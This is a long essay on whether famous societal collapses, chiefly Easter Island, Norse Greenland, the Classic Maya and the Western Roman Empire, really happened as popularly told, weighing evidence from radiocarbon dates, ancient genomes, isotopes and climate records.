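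A warning can look false because people acted on it and prevented the disaster. If someone in Tokugawa Japan warned that the forests were disappearing, and the authorities protected them as a result, the warning would look mistaken to anyone who checked only whether Japan collapsed. Kern and colleagues call this the "paradox of warning". We therefore have to find out why nothing happened before we count a warning as false.

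Unfulfilled warnings have probably disappeared from the record more often than fulfilled ones, because people have more reason to copy and quote a prophet whose city later burned. We can't count written warnings from Easter Island, because nobody can read the island's script. Diamond's 1995 article, as quoted in *Time to start making huge stone heads* (2009), refers to "any islander who tried to warn" about the shrinking forest. That islander is imaginary, so we can't ask how many others had warned of things that never happened.

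### Signals and noise

People may sometimes be able to see a decline coming, but warning signs are harder to recognise beforehand. In a 1962 book about the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, the historian Roberta Wohlstetter distinguished signals, which point to the coming danger, from noise, the irrelevant or misleading information around them. American officials had received signals of an attack, but these were mixed with a great deal of noise. After the event, she wrote, a signal is "always crystal clear", but beforehand it is "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings". Fischhoff says in *Judgment and Decision Making* that Wohlstetter's book strongly influenced his work on hindsight.

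Even if the signs were there, it may be unfair to say that people should have seen them. That criticism is fair only if people could have told the signs apart from everything else they were hearing.

Kern and colleagues tried to test whether clear signals had built up before the Iranian revolution and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, both in 1979. They used a language model to convert about 45,000 State Department cables about the two countries, sent from 1973 until those crises, into lists of numbers representing each cable's meaning. They then picked out cables that were very different from others sent around the same time. If signals had built up, such cables should have become more common. Instead, they were slightly more common in the earlier, quieter years. Some of those early cables reported student unrest in Iran that came to nothing at the time.

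An unusual cable is not necessarily a signal, since one that stood out strongly was about dried apricots. A real warning may also fail to stand out if everybody is repeating it. The team's second measure looked for abrupt changes in the cables' overall subject matter. It found more of these changes as 1979 approached, but they were no larger than some earlier ones. The study shows that clear signals do not always accumulate before a disaster, but it cannot show that there were none.

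Some officials foresaw the crisis in Afghanistan, at least in outline. Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, wrote of the growing Soviet involvement that "if ever there was a crisis foreseen well in advance", it was this one. But analysts had expected the Soviets to intervene gradually, and the Soviets instead invaded with more than 30,000 troops. Whether the crisis was foreseeable therefore depends on how we describe it. The philosopher Louis Mink made this point about famine, which we may expect to drive people from their homes even if we can't predict how many will leave, or when.

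People living through a collapse may see that things are going badly without seeing how they will end. A Norse Greenlander in a run of bad winters could have seen that the farm was in trouble, and perhaps the whole settlement, without foreseeing that every farm would be empty a century later. Decline can also become visible when there is little time left to do anything about it. In Iran, the American ambassador sent a cable titled "Thinking the Unthinkable" in November 1978, about ten weeks before the Shah fled.

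To show that people could have recognized a past decline at the time, a historian would need warnings that were written before the outcome and were specific enough to be proved wrong. Excluding warnings that people acted on, these should also be more common before collapses than in similar societies that survived.

Behaviour can be better evidence of what people believed than their words, especially where nobody wrote. People who sell land cheaply, move their families or fence off the remaining trees are giving something up to act on their beliefs. Such actions still need to be compared across places, since people also leave places that go on to prosper.

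Specialists could also test themselves. Kern and colleagues propose an experiment, which they are not sure is feasible, in which one group secretly marks possible signals in advance while another judges the same information without looking for signals. For ancient societies, someone could assemble the evidence up to a certain date from several islands, remove the names, and ask archaeologists which societies later collapsed. If they did no better than chance, it would be hard to blame the islanders for not foreseeing collapse. However, it would be difficult to find archaeologists who didn't recognise Easter Island from the evidence.

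## Did Easter Island collapse before Europeans arrived?

Researchers agree that Easter Island, or Rapa Nui, once had an extensive palm forest and had lost nearly all of it by the time Roggeveen arrived in 1722. They disagree about what destroyed the forest, how much the loss hurt the islanders (the Rapanui), and whether the population fell before Europeans came. The popular story combines answers to all three questions, but even if the islanders burned their trees, it doesn't follow that most of them then died.

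### How large was the population?

European visitors in the eighteenth century estimated the island's population at 1,500 to 3,000, according to *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas* (Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues, 2024). For the population to have crashed before Europeans arrived in 1722, it must once have been much higher. *Respect versus contempt for evidence* (Flenley, Butler and Bahn, 2007) cites a survey that estimated growth of 0.8 per cent a year for 800 years, which gives 15,000 people by the seventeenth century. If that is right, the population had fallen by 80 to 90 per cent by the time the visitors made their estimates.

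The projected population depends heavily on when people first arrived. At 0.8 per cent growth a year, about 26 settlers become 15,000 people in 800 years, but fewer than 1,000 in 450 years. Most recent work puts the settlement of Rapa Nui in the twelfth or thirteenth century. Flenley and colleagues argue for an earlier arrival, partly from language. In 1926, some Rapanui visited Mangareva, which is widely thought to be their ancestral home, and could not understand the people there. New Zealand Māori can still follow much of what Cook Islanders say after about 700 years apart. This would suggest that the Rapanui have been separated for longer, but languages do not change at a steady rate.

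Researchers have also estimated the peak population by calculating how many people the island could have fed. *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience* (DiNapoli, Crema and colleagues, 2021) describes simulations that gave a maximum of about 3,500 people if the soil supplied little nitrogen to crops and about 17,500 if it supplied a lot. Only the higher figure would mean that most of the population had disappeared before 1722. *Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis* (2024) favours lower estimates, because earlier researchers had overestimated the area of the islanders' rock gardens.

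Nobody has direct evidence that Easter Island ever had 15,000 people. The figure comes from assumptions about growth or food, so it can't show by itself that the population crashed.

### Rats, fire and palms

*Conflicting Views of Easter Island* (Flenley and Bahn, 2007) points out that the French navigator La Pérouse, who visited in 1786, blamed the bare landscape on the imprudence of the islanders' ancestors. The archaeologists Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo put much of the blame on the rats that came with the first settlers. Their paper *Chronology, deforestation, and "Collapse"* (2007) cites a plain on the Hawaiian island of Oʻahu, where rats destroyed the palm forest before people burned or felled it.

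*Reassessing the Role of Polynesian Rats (Rattus exulans) in Rapa Nui* (Hunt and Lipo, 2025) models how fast the rats could have multiplied. In the model, the island could have had 11.2 million rats within 47 years, or roughly one for every 15 square metres. If rats ate 95 per cent of the seeds, too few palms would sprout to replace the old ones. The model shows that rats could have stopped the forest from growing back, but it does not establish how many rats there were.

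They also studied rat bones from excavations at Anakena, a beach on the north coast. Some researchers had suggested that the islanders turned to eating rats when better food ran out. If so, rat bones should have become more common, but they became 93 per cent less common over time. This counts against the idea, but we would also expect it if the rats starved once the palm nuts were gone.

Rats eat palm nuts but not full-grown trees, and Flenley and colleagues point out that the palm's closest living relative may live for more than 700 years. If rats had only prevented new palms from growing after 1200, many old palms should still have been standing when Europeans arrived, but none were. People must have set fires on Rapa Nui, because charcoal always accompanies the loss of the forest there, unlike on the Hawaiian island, and researchers have found burnt palm stumps.

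RealKM's *Collapse of the Easter Island ecocide theory* describes a 2011 exchange on the blog of the environmental writer Mark Lynas, in which Diamond defended the older account. SourceWatch's *Easter Island (parable) arguments* includes the points that other Pacific islands had rats but kept their forests, and that most of the old palm nuts found outside caves have no tooth marks.

Hunt and Lipo answered Diamond in a text that the forum user Gucumatz later reposted. They objected that the best-known count, in which only 10 per cent of the nuts had tooth marks, was a count of fragments. When they broke up 25 nuts from Chile, all gnawed by rats, a much smaller share of the pieces had marks. This is a good reason to distrust the 10 per cent figure, but 25 nuts are not enough to establish the true one.

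The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Flenley and Bahn had always thought that rats did some of the damage. Hunt and Lipo told Diamond that they had never considered rats the only cause, and their 2025 study attributes the loss of the trees to both rats and human clearing. People could have burned the old trees while rats ate the nuts that would have replaced them.

Flenley and Bahn consider the dispute irrelevant, because people brought the rats and so caused the deforestation either way. That is fair if the question is whether the forest would have survived without people. The dispute matters more if the story is meant to be about recklessness, because the islanders could have stopped felling trees, but the rats would have kept eating the nuts regardless.

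### Hunger and drought

There is strong evidence that the islanders lost valuable resources. Flenley and colleagues report that several native land birds died out and 24 species of seabird stopped nesting. People collected smaller and smaller shellfish. Dolphin bones are missing from the later layers at Anakena, which suggests that the islanders no longer had canoes fit for the open sea. A study of 33,000 pieces of charcoal from hearths found that the islanders had largely switched from burning wood to burning grass from about 1640. Flenley and colleagues think people must be fairly desperate to cook this way.

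But none of this shows how many people went hungry. DiNapoli and colleagues say there is no evidence that palms were an important food, and think that clearing them made room for crops and helped the population grow. Jarman, Larsen and colleagues used isotopes in amino acids to study what people had eaten, and concluded that the islanders had adapted to their environment (*Diet of the prehistoric population of Rapa Nui (Easter Island, Chile)*, 2017). Flenley and colleagues treat the move to more laborious farming as a sign that food was short, while DiNapoli and colleagues treat it as a successful response.

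Hunt and Lipo also deny that the islanders needed palms to move their statues. In an experiment, a small group used ropes to "walk" an upright replica weighing several tons. Hunt and Lipo add that soft, fibrous palm trunks would have made poor rollers and canoes. If so, the islanders must have built their seagoing canoes from other trees, which also disappeared.

A severe drought may have made things worse. According to Rull (2024), the first evidence was a gap in the sediments of Lake Raraku, which suggested that the lake had dried out between about 1570 and 1720. In *Prolonged drought on Rapa Nui during the decline of megalithic monument construction* (2025), Stein, Curtin and colleagues studied sediments from a wetland and a crater lake elsewhere on the island. Plants make leaf wax using hydrogen from rainwater, and on Rapa Nui the proportion of heavy hydrogen in rain varies with how much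 of it falls, so old leaf wax in the mud preserves a record of rainfall. At both sites, the wax showed a change to persistent drought in the mid-sixteenth century. In the notes to their data, *Data from: Prolonged drought on Rapa Nui*, the team estimate that the island had 600 to 800 millimetres less rain a year from 1550 to 1720 than in the previous three centuries.

The drought offers a cause for the islanders' troubles that is unrelated to felling trees. It also fits Diamond's view that societies often survive environmental damage until the climate worsens. But leaf wax is evidence of past rainfall, not of population size. *What Really Happened on Easter Island* (2025), an announcement from Columbia Climate School, which led the study, presents the islanders as having adapted to the drought. That interpretation depends on separate evidence that the population did not crash.

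The drought study also revives a disagreement about the statues. Stein and colleagues link the dry centuries to a decline in monument building, changes in land use and new rituals, whereas DiNapoli and colleagues had argued that people kept building monuments steadily even after 1722. The end of statue building is one of the main signs of a cultural collapse, so its date matters even if the population never fell.

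### Spears or garden tools?

The islanders made many *mataʻa*, flaked points of black volcanic glass (obsidian) with a stem for attaching a handle. In the popular story, these are spearheads from the wars that followed the loss of the forest. Flenley and Bahn say the points became much more common after deforestation, and quote Georg Forster, a naturalist who visited with Captain Cook in 1774 and saw islanders carrying spears tipped with "black, glassy lava". Spanish visitors in 1770 had noticed scars on several people.

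Archaeologists who examined the worn edges of some points under a microscope concluded that people had used them to cut plants. Hunt and Lipo add that the points have irregular shapes and are most common in old gardens. They also note that Rapa Nui has no fortifications like those on more warlike Polynesian islands. In the published studies of skeletons, they found only two people who seemed to have died from violence, and one of them had a bullet wound.

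Flenley and colleagues reply that the microscope studies covered mostly simple flakes and very few mataʻa. Hunt and Lipo say the studies covered thousands of artefacts. Flenley and colleagues also argue that a deep cut from obsidian can kill without marking the bone, and that islanders could have hidden in caves instead of building forts. They accept that mataʻa probably had many uses.

People probably both gardened and fought with them. But Forster saw his spears 52 years after Roggeveen's visit, so they are weak evidence of war before that visit. The legends of war and famine are also weak evidence, because collectors wrote them down long after contact, and the ethnographer Alfred Métraux thought they were probably recent. The evidence for cannibalism is even weaker. Flenley and colleagues themselves say that archaeologists cannot reliably recognise it from human bones.

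Even frequent fighting would not show that the population crashed. Hunt and Lipo accept that the islanders sometimes fought, but think competing over statues kept most conflicts from becoming deadly.

### Radiocarbon dates

In *Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society*, Lima and colleagues (2020) made the best-known recent case for a crash. They combined 244 radiocarbon dates from 95 sites to estimate how the population had changed. Their estimate fell in 1430–1550 and again in 1640–1700, which they attributed to the loss of palms and a drier climate.

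DiNapoli and colleagues think the falls are artefacts of the method. Researchers use a calibration curve to turn radiocarbon measurements into calendar dates, and the usual calculation creates artificial peaks where the curve is steep. The curve for the southern hemisphere is steep between about 1375 and 1500, so a false peak there could look like a boom followed by a collapse. DiNapoli and colleagues also say that Lima and colleagues treated a single settlement at Anakena as about 15 sites and included about 70 dates from ceremonial places, which are weak evidence of population size.

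For their own study they used 201 dates from 47 places where people had lived or produced food. They described the population with this formula:

N(t) = N(t−1) × exp(r × [1 − N(t−1) ÷ K(t−1)])

N is the population, r is its growth rate, and K is the number of people the island can support. Growth slows as N approaches K. To allow for environmental change, they let K depend on forest cover and climate:

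K = exp(b₁ × forest cover + b₂ × dryness)

If losing the forest reduced the number of people the island could support, b₁ should be positive, and if drought reduced it, b₂ should be negative. The team tested four versions of the model: one with neither effect, one with each effect alone, and one with both.

For each version, they chose 250,000 random combinations of values and calculated the population history each would produce. They drew 110 simulated radiocarbon dates from each history, added realistic measurement errors, and calibrated them like real dates. They then kept the 1,000 combinations whose curves were closest to the real one. Because the simulated and real dates were calibrated in the same way, a false peak from calibration should appear in both curves.

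All four versions produced steady growth until 1722. The estimates of b₁ and b₂ were close to zero, and their ranges included both positive and negative values. The sample was too small to show which version was best, or whether the environment had no effect or one too small to detect.

DiNapoli and colleagues overstate their results when they say they "falsify" claims of a decline before European contact. They showed that smooth growth can explain the dates, but they did not test a model with a sudden crash caused by something else, such as war. The noise in 201 dates could also hide a modest fall in population. Still, their work removes most of the reason to believe in the crashes that Lima and colleagues reported. The archaeologist Seth Quintus, who was not part of the team, told the magazine Sapiens that the work adds to a growing body of evidence against the older accounts of collapse.

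### How a genome can reveal a crash

Ancient DNA provides a separate test, because a population crash leaves traces in the survivors' descendants. People inherit one copy of each chromosome from each parent. When a population is small, both copies are more likely to come from the same recent ancestor. In an idealised population of N people who mate at random, two copies of a gene have a 1 in 2N chance of coming from a single copy in the previous generation. If the population falls from 10,000 to 1,000, that chance rises from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 2,000.

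The length of the DNA stretches two people share shows roughly when their common ancestor lived. Chromosomes swap segments each time the body makes eggs or sperm, so inherited stretches get shorter with every generation. Geneticists measure these stretches in centimorgans, and a stretch of one centimorgan has about a 1 per cent chance of breaking in each generation. Stretches shared from an ancestor g generations back average about 50 ÷ g centimorgans, which is 10 for an ancestor five generations ago and 2 for one 25 generations ago. In people born around 1800, a population crash in 1650 would therefore typically leave longer shared stretches than the island's settlement centuries earlier.

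Moreno-Mayar and colleagues sequenced the genomes of 15 islanders from remains that collectors took to Paris in the 1870s and 1930s. The islanders were probably born around 1800, so their DNA could carry traces of a population crash in the 1600s but not of the disasters of the 1860s. None had detectable European ancestry. About 10 per cent of their DNA came from Native Americans, whom their Polynesian ancestors had met between about 1250 and 1430.

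The team mainly measured how often genetic variants at different points on a chromosome occur together. These links become stronger when a population is small, and swaps of DNA between chromosomes break up links between distant points first, so the pattern shows how the population's size changed over time. The team estimated that the population was smallest about 28 generations before these people were born and grew steadily afterwards. The low point was therefore around the year 1000, earlier than most estimates of the island's settlement, so either the dating is rough or the settlers' ancestors were already few in number.

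The method might have produced a steady curve even if the population had crashed. To check, the team simulated populations that shrank when people settled the island and again in the 1600s, varying the timing and size of both falls. They analysed the simulated genomes in the same way as the real ones. The simulation that best matched the real genomes had no second fall, and scenarios in which only 10 to 50 per cent of the population survived did not fit. A second test, based on the total length of identical stretches within each person's genome, ruled out crashes that left 20 per cent or fewer alive.

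This is the strongest evidence against the popular story, in which 80 to 90 per cent of the islanders disappeared, but the simulations do not clearly exclude a smaller disaster, such as a famine that killed a quarter of the population.

Another limitation is that the method estimates effective population size rather than the number of people. Effective population size is the size of an idealised population that would show the same genetic patterns. The simulations fitted best when growth was below 0.3 per cent a year. If the actual population had grown at that rate, it would only have quadrupled between 1250 and 1722, and about 700 settlers would have been needed to produce 3,000 islanders. It is safer to use the genomes to compare different histories, as Moreno-Mayar and colleagues do, than to calculate how many people were alive. They add that their data can't show how much people damaged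 the environment.

### The crash after 1722

The island's population did crash after Europeans arrived. Roggeveen's men shot several islanders on the first visit, and later ships brought diseases to which the Rapanui had no immunity. In the 1860s, Peruvian slave raiders kidnapped about a third of the population. A few captives returned after an international outcry, and smallpox then swept through the island. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues put the number of survivors at only 110. If the population had been 3,000 before, it had fallen by more than 96 per cent.

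Hunt and Lipo (2009), in *Revisiting Rapa Nui (Easter Island) "Ecocide"*, conclude that the island lost its forest and its people at different times and from different causes. Flenley and Bahn dislike accounts that blame Europeans for everything, and they have a point, because the islanders and their rats had transformed the island long before 1722. They also think that a society without canoe timber would eventually have "imploded" even if Europeans had never come. They may be right, but slave raids and smallpox make it impossible to find out.

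Part of the older account could be true even if the population never crashed. Tainter's definition of collapse does not require anyone to die, so the overthrow of the chiefs and the end of statue carving might count if both happened within a few decades. Flenley and colleagues argue that the intact platforms La Pérouse drew do not prove that people still practised the old religion, since churches also remained standing in the officially atheist Soviet Union. Genomes can't show whether such an upheaval happened, because a revolution need not reduce the population. But a change of rulers and religion is a much less frightening warning than mass starvation.

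In a 2010 review quoted in Savage Minds' *Questioning Collapse* (2010), Diamond saw no sense in trying to "redefine as heart-warmingly resilient a society in which everyone ends up dead". This is a fair objection to calling Norse Greenland a success. But researchers dispute whether most people on Easter Island died before 1722, and the genomes suggest that they did not.

Flenley and Bahn concede that they "have not proved that there was ecological disaster", although they think there probably was one. They compare the world's environmental problems to a car speeding towards you, and say that you should jump aside without waiting for proof that it will hit you. That is sensible if you can already see the danger, but Easter Island was supposed to help show that the danger is real, and an unproved disaster adds little to the evidence we have about the present.

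### The story in 2026

Many researchers who work on the island no longer believe that its society collapsed before European contact, according to the 2024 survey of its gardens, but the idea remains prominent in ecology, palaeoecology and mathematics. People outside archaeology who model collapses may still treat Easter Island as an established example.

Popular writers also still repeat the claim that the island collapsed before Europeans arrived. In *Rapa Nui Collapse and the Logic of No Return*, an article on the history website Brewminate, McIntosh (2026) rejects the idea that the islanders didn't know what they were doing, and mentions the slow pace of deforestation and their improvements in farming. Yet the article, published 17 months after the genome study, states as fact that the population had declined and many statues had fallen by the time Europeans arrived. Even Flenley and colleagues,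 who defend the collapse claim, accept that many of the statue platforms stayed intact until the end of the eighteenth century or later.

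## Do the other famous collapses hold up better?

Specialists dispute whether Easter Island suffered a disaster before Europeans came. They agree that the Norse farms in Greenland and many Maya cities emptied and that the Western Roman Empire broke up, but they disagree about the causes and what became of the people.

### Norse Greenland

Farmers from Iceland settled southwest Greenland around 985, in a large Eastern Settlement and a smaller Western Settlement about 240 miles to the northwest. The western farms were empty by about 1400 and the eastern ones by about 1450.

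The usual moral is that the Norse died out because they were stubborn. *Can we stop our footprint stamping out all life?*, a Times Higher Education review of Diamond's book, says they apparently looked down on the Inuit, learned nothing from them, and clung to "inappropriate values and methods". Diamond, in his 2003 talk *Why do societies collapse*, blames soil erosion, the loss of wood they needed to make iron, and a colder climate. He adds that cold need not be fatal, because the Inuit did better in it.

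The bones of the Norse provide a test of whether they refused to change. Seafood contains more of a heavy form of carbon, carbon-13, than food from Greenland's pastures does, and bone reflects what a person ate over the previous 5 to 20 years. Arneborg, Lynnerup and Heinemeier (2012), in *Human Diet and Subsistence Patterns in Norse Greenland AD c.980–AD c.1450*, put a diet with protein only from the land at −19.2 on the usual scale, and one with protein only from the sea at −13.4. If δ is a person's score, then roughly

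share of protein from the sea = (δ + 19.2) ÷ 5.8

Bones from someone who died around 1020 had a carbon isotope value of −18.0, which implies a diet of 21 per cent seafood. Bones from someone who died around 1418 had a value of −14.4, which implies 83 per cent. With a few exceptions, the Norse began getting more than half their diet from seafood in the late thirteenth century. One exception was a bishop whose bones probably reflect what he had eaten at home in Norway. Most of the seafood was seal, according to ScienceNordic's *Greenland's Viking settlers feasted on seals, then left*.

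The Norse therefore changed their diet enormously but kept farming. Jackson, Arneborg and colleagues argue in *Disequilibrium, Adaptation, and the Norse Settlement of Greenland* (2018) that the Norse hunted so that they could remain farmers. They wove warmer woollens, but archaeologists have found no Inuit-style sealskin clothes on their farms. They never adopted the Inuit harpoon. As the climate worsened, they gathered on the better pastures of the inner fjords, further from the migrating seals they increasingly relied on. Manure, a sensible remedy for poor hay in Norway, could make the problem worse in Greenland because richer soil held more water, froze harder and thawed later.

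This milder version of the old moral is better supported. Jackson and colleagues reject Diamond's claim that the Norse ruined their land, because erosion was patchier than many accounts suggest and did little harm to the hayfields. But their conclusion that Norse farming had reached its "adaptive limits" relies partly on hindsight. If the farms had lasted until 1650, historians might cite the same seals and woollens as proof of flexibility.

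Norse hunters also travelled far for walrus ivory, which they sold to Europe. Ruiz-Puerta, Jarrett and colleagues (2024), in *Greenland Norse walrus exploitation deep into the Arctic*, compared DNA from 31 traded pieces of walrus, mostly skull fragments that workshops had discarded, with DNA from 100 walruses of known origin. Early pieces came mainly from herds near Iceland and the Greenland settlements. Later ones came mostly from the High Arctic, and 14 of the 31 matched a herd between northwest Greenland and Canada. A ship would have needed about 30 days to sail out and 15 to sail back, leaving two to four weeks for hunting. These voyages took men away from the hay harvest. The Norse may have bought some of this ivory from the Inuit.

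The Greenland Norse travelled north for walrus rather than staying on their farms until the settlements failed. But the ivory trade suggests a different ecological warning, about overhunting. The Norse had already hunted Iceland's walruses to extinction, and they may have gone north because they had depleted the nearer herds in Greenland too. Thirty-one pieces are too few to establish whether that was the reason.

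The trade also made them dependent on foreign buyers. In 1327 Greenland paid a church tax in ivory worth more than the annual tax from about 4,000 Icelandic farms. Then plague struck Norway, merchants found walrus products in Russia, and the German towns that came to dominate northern trade wanted dried fish and cloth. The Greenlanders had little of either to sell, and no timber to build large ships. Iron became so scarce that some farmers made axe heads from whalebone.

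Live Science's *Drought helped push the Vikings out of Greenland, new study finds* describes a recent study of mud from a lake beside a former Norse farm in the Eastern Settlement. The mud showed no large fall in temperature while the Norse lived there, but it showed a drying trend that had begun before they came and would have reduced the supply of hay. The archaeologist Orri Vésteinsson objected that nobody had shown the drying was severe enough to matter.

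Marisa Borreggine and colleagues add flooding as a possible contributor in *Sea-level rise in Southwest Greenland as a contributor to Viking abandonment* (2023). As Greenland's ice sheet grew, its weight pushed the land down and its gravity pulled the sea towards it. In their model, the sea rose by up to 3.3 metres during the settlement, and the shore retreated by hundreds of metres. Harvard Gazette's *Did rising seas drive Vikings out of Greenland?* (2023) reports that three-quarters of Norse sites lay within a kilometre of flooding. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the Norse farmed along fjords, and a farm that close to flooding need not have flooded itself. The study also doesn't fit easily with the lake mud, which shows neither the colder nor the snowier climate that would make an ice sheet grow, though conditions on the ice may have been different.

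Diamond used the Norse to warn us against choosing badly. Borreggine also drew a warning from them, but on the grounds that they had no choice, telling the Harvard Gazette that they were "locked into" their changing climate, whereas we can do something about ours.

Nobody knows whether the last Norse Greenlanders died there or left. Diamond maintains that they died out, and has said that they starved. In *From the Editors of Questioning Collapse* (McAnany, Yoffee and colleagues, 2010), his critics reply that Niels Lynnerup, who studied the skeletons, found no evidence of starvation. This is good evidence, but incomplete, because the last people to die may have had nobody to bury them. Vésteinsson told Live Science that the Norse "still had plenty of food in the pantry". The archaeologist Kevin Smith suggested that some moved to Iceland, where an epidemic in 1402–04 had killed as many as half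 the people and emptied many farms. The Norse do not seem to have merged with the Inuit, since a large genetic study cited by Jackson and colleagues found no Norse ancestry in modern Greenlanders.

### Iceland and the Inuit

Iceland is the obvious comparison with Norse Greenland. Its settlers had the same ancestors, animals and farming methods, and by Diamond's own account they damaged their land about as badly as anyone in Europe. The epidemic probably killed more Icelanders than lived in Norse Greenland at its peak, which Jackson and colleagues estimate at 1,400 to 2,200 people. Yet Iceland survived, and few writers use it as a warning.

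If erosion had been the main cause of Norse Greenland's collapse, Iceland should have been at least as likely to fail. One important difference is that Iceland had fish and wool to sell when the market for ivory declined. That supports a trade explanation but doesn't prove it, because Iceland also had more people, a milder climate and a shorter route to Norway.

Diamond compares the Norse with the Inuit, who did cope better with the cold. But the Inuit reached Greenland in the thirteenth century with boats, clothes and weapons that their ancestors had developed over many generations in the Arctic. A Norse farmer could not have acquired all this by being more open-minded. Inuit children learned to hunt with miniature harpoons and kayaks, while Norse children learned to herd sheep.

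The Inuit also had to give up a way of life. *Living in an oasis*, a study of far northwest Greenland, describes how they arrived as whalers and could live much as they had in Alaska. Within a century or two they probably could no longer live this way, perhaps because they were running out of wood or the whales had changed their routes. They moved south and eventually made full use of the land the Norse had left. If some of the Norse sailed for Iceland, they too responded to trouble by moving, yet we call them a failure and the Inuit adaptable.

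A third people, the Late Dorset, almost never appears in the popular story. They had lived in the Arctic long before the Inuit but vanished within about a century of the Inuit's arrival, so knowing how to live in the cold was evidently not enough to save them.

### The Maya droughts

Lester Brown blamed the Maya collapse on deforestation and soil loss, while other writers mainly blame drought. In both accounts, the Maya ignored the limits of their environment and disappeared.

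Between about 800 and 1000, many large cities in the southern part of the Maya region lost their rulers and most of their people. Scientists have known since the 1990s that these centuries were dry, but they could seldom date a drought well enough to compare it with the history of a particular city. James, Carolin and colleagues (2025) dated droughts much more precisely in *Classic Maya response to multiyear seasonal droughts in Northwest Yucatán, Mexico*, using a stalagmite that grew about a millimetre a year in visible layers.

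The team took about 12 samples from each layer and measured the heavy oxygen in them. Summer rain normally contains less heavy oxygen than dry-season rain, so the lowest reading in each layer marks its summer. If even that reading is unusually high, the summer rains were poor. The team counted an extreme drought when this happened at least three years in a row.

Between 871 and 1021 they found eight such droughts. The longest lasted 13 years, from 929 to 942, give or take six years. The longest drought in the region's written records, which cover 1500 to 1900, lasted ten years. Droughts like these could certainly kill, since historians estimate that famines after crop failures under Spanish rule killed between 20 and 50 per cent of the Maya population.

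James and colleagues then compared two cities in the north. Uxmal's inscriptions date only from 895 to 907, a period with two extreme droughts, and a third followed soon after. The city's political system ended around 950, about eight years after the 13-year drought. Chichén Itzá, less than 100 miles away, went through the same dry decades. An older part of the city declined, but a newer part flourished into the late 900s and declined only in the early to mid-1000s, during another severe drought.

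The match at Uxmal is weaker evidence than it looks. By the team's dates, extreme droughts struck in 893–897, 899–905, 912–916 and 929–942. Between 893 and 952, only two years (927 and 928) were neither in a drought nor within ten years after one, so a historian could almost certainly have found a drought to blame whenever Uxmal fell in that period. The case for drought therefore rests mainly on what we know about its effects. A link is plausible because Uxmal's region had no easily reached rivers or natural wells and depended on stored rainwater.

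The stalagmite can't settle what happened in the south either. It grew in the north, and this part of its record begins in 871, decades after the southern troubles started.

### The dry north

Writers who cite the Maya as a warning seldom mention that some northern cities rose while the southern ones were emptying. The northwest gets about 300 to 600 millimetres of rain a year, and the southeast gets 1,200 to 1,600. If a lack of water had been enough to destroy Maya cities, we would expect the northern ones to have been abandoned first.

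Defenders of the drought theory can answer that northerners were used to dry conditions, and that a city that depends on heavy rain may suffer more when the rain fails. That is reasonable, but it means the damage depended on how people lived as well as on the weather. James and colleagues suggest that Chichén Itzá coped partly because it collected tribute from a wide area and may have traded for maize. Its people may have coped partly by leaving others worse off, as the Dutch merchants did when they sold grain during shortages.

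Scholars who disagree over whether the Maya collapsed are often talking about different things. Most of the southern cities collapsed by almost any definition, but the Maya people survived, and more than 7 million of them live in Mexico and Central America today, according to Grist. "Maya civilisation" is harder to judge because it could mean the kings and their monuments, or the language, farming and beliefs of everyone else. James and colleagues point out that when a city stopped carving dated monuments, its political system had probably declined, but people may have gone on living there.

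The Maya did not vanish, since 7 million are alive today, but that figure is almost no guide to how many people died in the ninth century. If only 100,000 had survived, growth of less than 0.4 per cent a year would have produced 7 million by now. To find out how many died, archaeologists have to count houses and graves from the time and work out how many of the missing people had moved.

### The half of Rome that survived

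On 24 August 410, slaves opened a gate of Rome to the Visigoths, who carried out the first sack of the city in eight centuries. Researchers who study societal collapse have long treated Rome's fall as a model, according to *Collapse? What Collapse?*, Andrew Lawler's report in *Science*.

Rome is a strange model for modern warnings because scholars don't agree on why it fell. In 1984 the German historian Alexander Demandt listed some 210 causes that writers had proposed, including both centralisation and decentralisation, and both capitalism and communism. Some of these causes may be real, and several could have worked together. But with so many to choose from, a writer who fears almost anything about the present can find a scholar who has blamed it for the fall of Rome. Finding a cause on the list is therefore no evidence for a warning based on it.

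Historians also disagree about how bad the fall was. Since the 1970s, many have preferred to call it a transformation because so much continued. Germanic kings took over from Roman governors but often kept Roman laws and officials, the Church grew stronger, and spoken Latin slowly turned into French, Spanish and Italian.

The archaeologist Bryan Ward-Perkins attacked this view in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005) with evidence about everyday goods. Under the empire, even quite poor households could own good pottery from distant workshops, and ordinary buildings had tiled roofs. After the empire broke up, such things became rare in much of the West. Coins dropped out of daily use in many places, and in Britain potters stopped using the wheel.

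Ward-Perkins has the better evidence on whether ordinary people were worse off, which is the question that matters for a warning. Institutions survived where kings kept Roman law, but the loss of tiled roofs on farmhouses shows that ordinary people lost something too. Still, broken pots measure trade and manufacturing more directly than hunger. A farmer who no longer paid Roman taxes might have eaten better even if his pottery was worse. Conditions also varied widely, so evidence from Britain, where the decline was especially steep, is a poor guide to Italy or Spain.

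The eastern half of the Roman Empire is the best comparison, though it seldom appears in popular warnings. It had the same laws, a similar army and bureaucracy, and at least as many Christians, and it also faced Goths and Huns. Yet it outlived the western half by almost a thousand years. A writer who blames the western collapse on Christianity, bureaucracy or despotism has to explain why these did not also bring down Constantinople in the fifth century.

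Historians usually point to differences in wealth and geography. The East had richer provinces, and the sea and the walls of its capital kept invaders in the Balkans from reaching most of them. These explanations make less exciting lessons because few modern countries can learn much from the East's geography.

The two halves of the Roman Empire were not independent cases, which weakens the comparison. The Goths who sacked Rome had spent years in the Balkans before they turned on Italy, so the East was safer partly because its enemies went west. Some definitions also count the East's later simplification, in the seventh century, as a collapse.

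### Is resilience a moral too?

Middleton has long objected to stories that use a climate study to explain the destruction of a civilisation. One example concerns the Harappan cities of the Indus Valley. The researchers reported that from about 3,900 years ago settlements shrank, many emptied, and people moved east, which does not amount to a sudden end. In *Demystifying Collapse* (2020), the historian John Haldon and colleagues similarly argue that the word "collapse" often just dramatises the past and draws attention away from the people who lived through it.

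The best-known attack on Diamond is *Questioning Collapse* (2009), a collection of essays edited by the archaeologists Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee. The contributors challenged his cases one at a time. Their general objection, according to Savage Minds, is that societies have no clear boundaries and do not make choices as a person does. What looks like a society's choice may be the combined effect of many people's decisions. One contributor noted that Norse Greenland lasted longer than any of the modern societies Diamond counts as successes.

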